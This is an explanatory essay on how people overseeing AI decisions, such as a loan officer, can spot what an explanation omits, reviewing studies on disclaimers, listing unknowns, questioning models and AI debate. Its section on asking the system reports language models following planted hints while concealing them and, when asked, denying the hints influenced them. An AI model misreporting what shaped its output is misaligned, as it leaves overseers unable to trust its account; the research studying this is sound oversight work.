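This is the best evidence that an interface can teach people to recognise what an explanation leaves open. The improvement carried over to new applicants after the chatbot was removed, and it doesn't seem to come only from a greater willingness to answer "cannot tell". People who had used the fuller chatbot got 80.4% of the chart's answerable questions right, so they answered "cannot tell" to at most 19.6% of them. Their d′, which measures how well they distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones,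 was therefore at least 1.26. People with only the note could have matched that only if they answered "cannot tell" to about 3% or fewer of the answerable questions.

The paper gives less clear evidence that the chatbots also helped people read what the chart did show. It reports that accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 67.6% with the note to 79.2% and 80.4% with the two chatbots. But its overall scores for the first and third groups are 4 to 5 points higher than its separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions imply, so some of these figures must be wrong.

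The second explanation appears to have added a lot, but no group received a second explanation without a statement of limits. The experiment also did not test a fixed list of omissions. The brief note was the closest thing to a fixed statement of scope, but it described what the explanation showed, not what was missing.

People who had learned the chart's limits also rated it as less detailed than did people who saw only the note, although the chart was the same. Readers of the one-sided school article felt they had enough information, and a scope statement can apparently weaken that feeling. The feeling returned when the chatbot also gave a second explanation, and people found this version more useful. A second explanation helps if it fills the gap that matters, but it could also reassure an overseer while a different gap remains.

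#### Would this reveal a hidden dependency?

The chatbot's designers had written down the limits of each kind of explanation, including the mistakes people had made in the interviews, and the test covered the same kinds of mistakes. A bank building a tool to reveal an unknown proxy would not have this advantage. A chatbot built this way could tell the loan officer that her chart doesn't show how a factor would affect other applicants, but it could not tell her that the college stands in for gender unless somebody had already discovered and recorded the link.

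She would also have to ask questions. About 78% of participants' questions went beyond what their explanation could answer, which suggests that people want to know more. But the researchers required each person to ask at least ten questions, and the averages in the two chatbot groups were only 11.4 and 12.1, so few people seem to have asked many more than they had to.

### Time and ignored warnings

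The chatbots added about six minutes to an experiment that took ten minutes without them. People spent three to four minutes per applicant asking questions, so an officer who did this for 40 applications would need more than two hours. If she remembers the explanations' limits, she might need the chatbot only once, as training. But the experiment tested people straight after they used the chatbot, so it can't show whether they would remember the limits a month later.

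A short warning takes much less time, but people may stop reading it. Bo and colleagues raise this possibility about their own disclaimer, since each participant saw only four pieces of advice. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, reports signs of such "banner blindness" among 52 people who read short passages of advice with disclaimers in different positions. The disclaimer's position didn't significantly affect how much people said it had influenced them. But people rated its influence at an average of 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 when there was one. A disclaimer they never saw can't have influenced them, so these ratings are poor evidence about whether people ignore warnings. The study also didn't follow anyone over time.

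One participant told Todkar that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in it. A single comment can't show how common this reaction is, but a scope statement could plausibly have the same effect. An overseer might assume that a system that discloses some gaps has disclosed all of them.

Warnings given only at the start may not have much influence either. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave 418 people in the UK one of five introductions to an AI that checks photographs for skin cancer. One introduction warned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could change the result a lot. The researchers measured how closely people's trust matched the AI's performance on 15 cases. The set of cases a person saw explained much more of the variation in this match than the introduction did, and people didn't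 get steadily better at judging the AI as they went along.

Even an overseer who reads every warning might sensibly stop acting on them. If 1 in 20 loan rejections has a hidden dependency and every screen carries the same scope statement, 95 out of 100 warnings will lead her to search for something that isn't there. Bo and colleagues suggest showing disclaimers only when errors are especially likely, but the bank would then need some idea of which rejections have a hidden dependency. If it knew that the college stood in for gender, it could put that on the screen instead of a warning.

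## Review procedures that send people looking for omissions

An overseer can write down what might be missing, question the system, or have a second system criticise the first, even when nothing on the screen indicates a gap. Most tests of these procedures used trivia questions, house prices or summaries, so they are only indirect evidence about incomplete explanations.

### Listing causes before deciding

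In this procedure, the overseer reads the output and the factors in the explanation, then writes down other factors that could have led to the same output before deciding. Russo and Kolzow concluded that people underestimate missing branches on a fault tree mainly because they don't think of the missing causes. If so, spending a minute thinking of some should help.

Professional experience is apparently not enough to make people notice omissions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a 1988 study in which Dubé-Rioux and Russo gave a fault tree to managers in the hospitality industry. The researchers had removed six of the twelve causes listed under one branch. The managers should have moved the probability of all six to "all other", but they moved very little of it.

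A manager who extends the list can add only the causes she thinks of. In the car experiment, the first pruned tree lacked branches that accounted for 39.0% of failures. A student who remembered the ignition system, but not the starter or mischief, would still have missed the causes of 24.6% of all failures.

Asking for a longer list may not solve this. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who know little about a subject can take the difficulty of producing a long list as a sign that other causes are rare. A form with two blank lines for other causes might therefore work better for a new loan officer than a form with ten.

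Listing possible causes can also create false alarms. Nearly every rejection could have had causes that the explanation doesn't mention, and an overseer who has written some down may doubt a decision that none of them affected.

### Listing unknowns

The overseer can instead list facts she doesn't have. Walters, Fernbach and colleagues tested this as a remedy for overconfidence in *Known Unknowns* (2015). In their first study, 134 students answered trivia questions and gave reasons for feeling more or less sure of their answers. Most wrote more about what they knew than about what they didn't, and those who wrote more about unknowns were less overconfident. But people who already felt unsure may have had more unknowns to mention.

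The second study tested the procedure in an experiment with 254 participants, who answered eight four-option questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. One group first wrote down two missing facts that would have helped. For a question about which of four cars had the largest engine, the instructions gave the example "I don't know what a CX-5 is". Another group used an older technique, "consider the alternative", writing two reasons why an option they had rejected might be right.

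| | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| List two unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |
| Consider the alternative | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |

Overconfidence here is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers. Listing unknowns reduced it by 8.0 points, but only 4.3 of those points came from lower confidence. The other 3.7 came from a rise in correct answers that was not statistically significant. The procedure isn't supposed to change people's answers.

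The third study gives cleaner evidence. Its 250 participants answered ten questions normally and then ten more using one of the two procedures. Listing unknowns lowered average confidence from 67.8% to 62.8% and left accuracy almost unchanged, so overconfidence fell from 5.5 percentage points to 0.8. Confidence fell by only 2 points among participants who considered the alternative.

A procedure that made people doubt everything would be of little use to an overseer, so Walters and colleagues checked where confidence dropped. Overconfidence fell from 15.3 points to 6.8 on subjects where people were normally overconfident, such as the calories in foods, but barely changed on subjects where they were well calibrated or underconfident. An overseer would want this pattern, but the difference between the two kinds of subject fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063).

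Participants couldn't look up the facts they listed, which may be why their accuracy didn't improve in the third study. An overseer often can, and the list gives her specific things to search for. If writing two unknowns takes a minute per loan application, 40 applications would take an extra 40 minutes, plus search time.

These procedures are limited mainly by what a person can recognise as missing. Walters and colleagues distinguish retrievable from unretrievable unknowns, using the example of judging whether Iraq had nuclear weapons before the 2003 war. An analyst who knows that such weapons need enriched uranium may forget to ask whether Iraq has any. This is a retrievable unknown, because a prompt could remind her. For someone who doesn't know that uranium matters, the gap is unretrievable, and they can't list it however often they are asked.

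### Reflecting on what the model cannot see

People sometimes have information that a model lacks. For example, a doctor can see that a patient is distressed, while the model has only test results. In one review procedure, the screen lists the facts that the model didn't receive, and the overseer considers whether they should change the output.

*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 664 people who predicted house prices. Participants saw eight facts about each house and a prediction from a linear regression model that had received only five of those facts. The model did not receive the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating or a rating of the house's materials and finish.

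Everyone practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each one, and then predicted the prices of 12 more without feedback. One group heard nothing about the missing facts. A second group read a message about them once, before practising. A third group read the same message and then saw the three facts highlighted on every house.

Without the highlighting, many experienced house browsers ignored the model. One wrote that its predictions "did not help my own predictions at all". The highlighting brought their predictions much closer to a combination of the model's price and the three missing facts.

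Neither kind of prompt significantly changed their accuracy compared with no message, though. On average, people's estimates were closer to the true price than the model's by $17,466 with no message, $15,560 with the single message and $20,226 with the highlighting.

There may have been little for the prompts to improve, because the three facts were on everyone's screen and practice with feedback taught people to use them. Across all three groups, 80% of participants' written comments mentioned at least one of these facts. Holstein and colleagues suggest that prompts might help more when people have hundreds of facts to go through and never learn the outcome, as in child welfare screening.

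The single message seemed to increase errors slightly among the 492 people with less experience, perhaps because they learned to distrust the model without learning how to correct it. This result is barely statistically significant, and the analysis probably overstates its certainty because it allowed for differences between houses but not between people.

The type of heating is the most relevant of the three facts to hidden dependencies. It predicted prices well on its own, but giving it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.8%, because the model could already infer most of that information from other facts. Holstein and colleagues warn that people could "double count" such a fact by adjusting for it when the model has already taken it into account indirectly. A model's output can therefore depend indirectly on a fact the model was never given.

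### Asking the system what influenced it

An overseer can also read the system's explanation, ask the system whether anything else affected the output, and follow up on the answer. This requires a system that can answer questions, so most of the evidence comes from language models.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) planted hints in multiple-choice questions and checked whether 11 models mentioned them. The tests ran in December 2025 and included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Some looked like hidden data marking an option as verified, and others were statements that a user who was usually correct believed a particular answer.

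When the models had to reason step by step, they mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 tests. Telling them beforehand that someone was monitoring their reasoning did not significantly change this rate (21.8%). When Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints and whether these had influenced them, the models said in 99.4% of the tests that they had noticed.

The 99.4% is less impressive than it sounds because the follow-up question told the models what to look for, and they could still reread the original question in the conversation. Mehta acknowledges that the models may have reported a hint because the follow-up question suggested one. The models also weren't asked the follow-up question about hint-free tests, which would have shown how often they say yes when there is no hint.

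An overseer also needs to know whether the hint affected the answer, and the models' reports on this look much worse. In the main experiment, models chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in 382 tests. When Mehta asked, they admitted it in 65 of these and denied it in 317. Since nearly all models said they had noticed the hints, they were probably denying, in most cases, that the hints had influenced them. Some of these denials may have been true. Models chose one of the other two wrong answers 1,075 times, so if all wrong answers were equally tempting, they would have picked the hinted one roughly 540 times even if the hint had no effect. They actually picked it 1,281 times, including the times they mentioned the hint.

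#### Requiring a report

In another group of tests, models were told to check for hints before answering and to state whether they would follow them. The models mentioned the hint every time in the main experiment, and 85% to 90% of the time in a smaller one with more kinds of hint. But when Mehta gave the same instruction with questions that contained no hint, 68.2% of the responses still counted as reporting one. At that rate, if 5 of 100 outputs had a hidden hint, an overseer would get about 5 true reports and 65 false ones.

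The true rate of false reports may be much lower. Mehta counted a response as a report if it contained certain words, including "hint", "metadata" and "notice", and nobody checked the scoring by hand. The paper mentions no exception for denials, so a model that wrote "I notice no hints" could have been counted as reporting one.

In a separate comparison, accuracy also fell from 43.6% to 27.7% when reports were required, and the share of answers that followed the hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Writing about the hint may have drawn the models towards it. Mehta notes that the groups didn't answer matched questions, so harder questions could explain part of the drop in accuracy.

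#### Why the measurements disagree

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available and found that they mentioned influential hints far more often. The main estimate was 69.7%, compared with Mehta's 20.7%. Both studies included DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as did *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, an earlier study by Chen and colleagues (2025). The estimates for this one model range from 32% to 95%:

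| Measurement | Tests counted | What counted as a mention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta | All tests with a hint | Certain words in the response | 32% |
| Chen and colleagues | Answers the hint influenced | A language model's judgment | 39% |
| Young, main scorer | Answers the hint changed | A language model's judgment that the reasoning relied on the hint | 75% |
| Young, second scorer | Answers the hint changed | Certain words or, failing that, the majority view of three models | 95% |

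One reason is that the studies counted different cases. In an example from Mehta's paper, a question asked what GDP stands for, and a tag marked a wrong answer as verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored the tag and answered correctly. Mehta counted this as a failure to mention the hint, although the hint hadn't changed the answer. Young asked each question with and without the hint and counted only answers that switched to the hinted option.

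The rate at which a model mentions hints can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated over all hints or only those the model followed. Suppose a model follows 30 of 100 hints, and mentions 24 of those and 6 of the 70 it ignores. It has mentioned 30% of all the hints but 80% of the ones it followed. The second figure is the relevant one for hidden dependencies.

The result also depends on the scoring rule. Young applied both scorers to the same 10,276 answers and got 69.7% with one and 82.6% with the other. The gap was largest for hints that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, where the results were 53.9% and 97.3%. If a model writes that the professor prefers B, then derives B from a formula, a search for the word "professor" finds a mention, but a judge who asks whether the reasoning relied on the professor could reasonably say that it didn't.

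Young suggests that more explicit hints may help explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored so much higher than in Chen's study. The model may also have changed between the two studies, and the scorers may have applied different standards.

In practice, it may matter most whether the overseer sees the model's reasoning or only its final answer. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%, so someone who read only its final answers would never learn about the hint.

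Models also seem more likely to mention influences that look improper. Young found that they acknowledged 79.4% of influential hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own previous answer. If this pattern extends to other decisions, a model might disclose an obvious breach of the rules but omit a factor that looks routine.

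Neither Mehta's nor Young's study had people review the models' answers, so the results show what an overseer might learn by asking, but not whether she would think to ask or judge the reply correctly.

### A second system that argues against the first

In the simplest version of this procedure, a second system lists flaws in the output, and the overseer checks each one before deciding. In a debate, two systems argue for different answers and the overseer chooses between them.

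In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries that answered questions about a passage. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. The critiques helped people find both ordinary mistakes and flaws that writers had planted to mislead readers. The flaws included omissions, since a critique could object that a summary had left out a relevant point. But the 50% figure combines omissions with other problems, so it doesn't show how much the critiques helped people find omissions.

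A critic that reports a problem every time will also produce false alarms. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) found that models caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. This suggests that the overseer's check is worth the time it takes.

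Debate has helped people judge questions they couldn't easily settle alone. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), people answered questions about stories they had not read. They were right 88% of the time after a debate between two models, compared with 60% with no help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) studied claims about COVID-19, a topic on which people often start with strong opinions. People judged the claims about 10% more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after hearing from one adviser.

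#### What an opponent needs to know

Judging a factor that someone has named is easier than thinking of it yourself, as in the car experiment. A single adviser who wants to seem convincing has little reason to name a factor that weakens their case, but an opponent has a reason to. In Khan's experiment, both debaters had read the story, so if one quoted a misleading passage, the other could quote the lines that the first had left out.

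An opponent that sees only the overseer's screen lacks this advantage. It can point out a gap in the argument but not a fact the screen doesn't show. Walters and colleagues raise a related problem with human devil's advocates, who may find it easier to argue for a specific alternative than to work out what someone else doesn't know.

Even a well-informed critic may not report a flaw. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models left relevant knowledge about flaws out of their critiques. A debater may also have no incentive to reveal an omission that helps both sides. If two systems recommend different interest rates for the same applicant, and both rates depend on her gender, neither system gains by mentioning it.

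### One rejected loan, five procedures

Suppose the loan officer's chart shows that loan size, income and a degree from Bryn Mawr counted against an applicant. The officer doesn't know that Bryn Mawr is a women's college, and the model never received the applicant's gender.

If she **lists causes**, she will probably write down the applicant's credit history, existing debts and time in her job. These are sensible, but none of them would lead her to consider gender. She might add gender if the bank had trained her to look for discrimination, but she would still have to connect it to the college.

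**Listing unknowns** gives her a better chance. She could easily write "I don't know anything about Bryn Mawr", much like "I don't know what a CX-5 is". A quick search would tell her that it is a women's college, which would give her a reason to ask why the model penalises it. This works only if she realises that she doesn't know. The participant in the lending study who decided that an applicant "didn't go to a good college" would not have thought to look the college up.

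**Reflecting on what information the model lacks** could make reviewers more likely to miss a hidden dependency. An accurate prompt would tell the officer that the model has no access to the applicant's gender, and she might conclude that gender played no part. But the applicant's college had already given the model much of that information, just as other facts about the houses had given Holstein's model most of the information that the type of heating would have provided.

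Asking the system whether it used gender could produce the same false reassurance, because "gender was not an input" is a true answer. She would learn more by changing the application and watching the score. Replacing Bryn Mawr with one mixed college would confirm only that the college matters, which the chart already shows. But suppose she tries three women's colleges and three mixed ones, and the women's colleges get the three lowest scores. If the scores had nothing to do with gender, this would happen by chance only one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six colleges score lowest.

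Six changes might take her a few minutes, and the result would apply to every applicant from those colleges. But she has to suspect gender before she can choose the colleges. If she instead tried 15 groupings, by region, religion and so on, she would have about an even chance of finding at least one equally striking pattern by luck.

A second system might lead the officer to suspect an omission. A language model assigned to argue for approval could probably identify Bryn Mawr as a women's college, and pointing this out would support its case. It might also object that income is correlated with gender, but that objection applies to most applications, so the officer would have something to investigate on nearly all of them. If the proxy were an internal code for the branch where the applicant applied, the model would have no more information than the officer about who uses that branch, unless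 the bank gave it the customer records.
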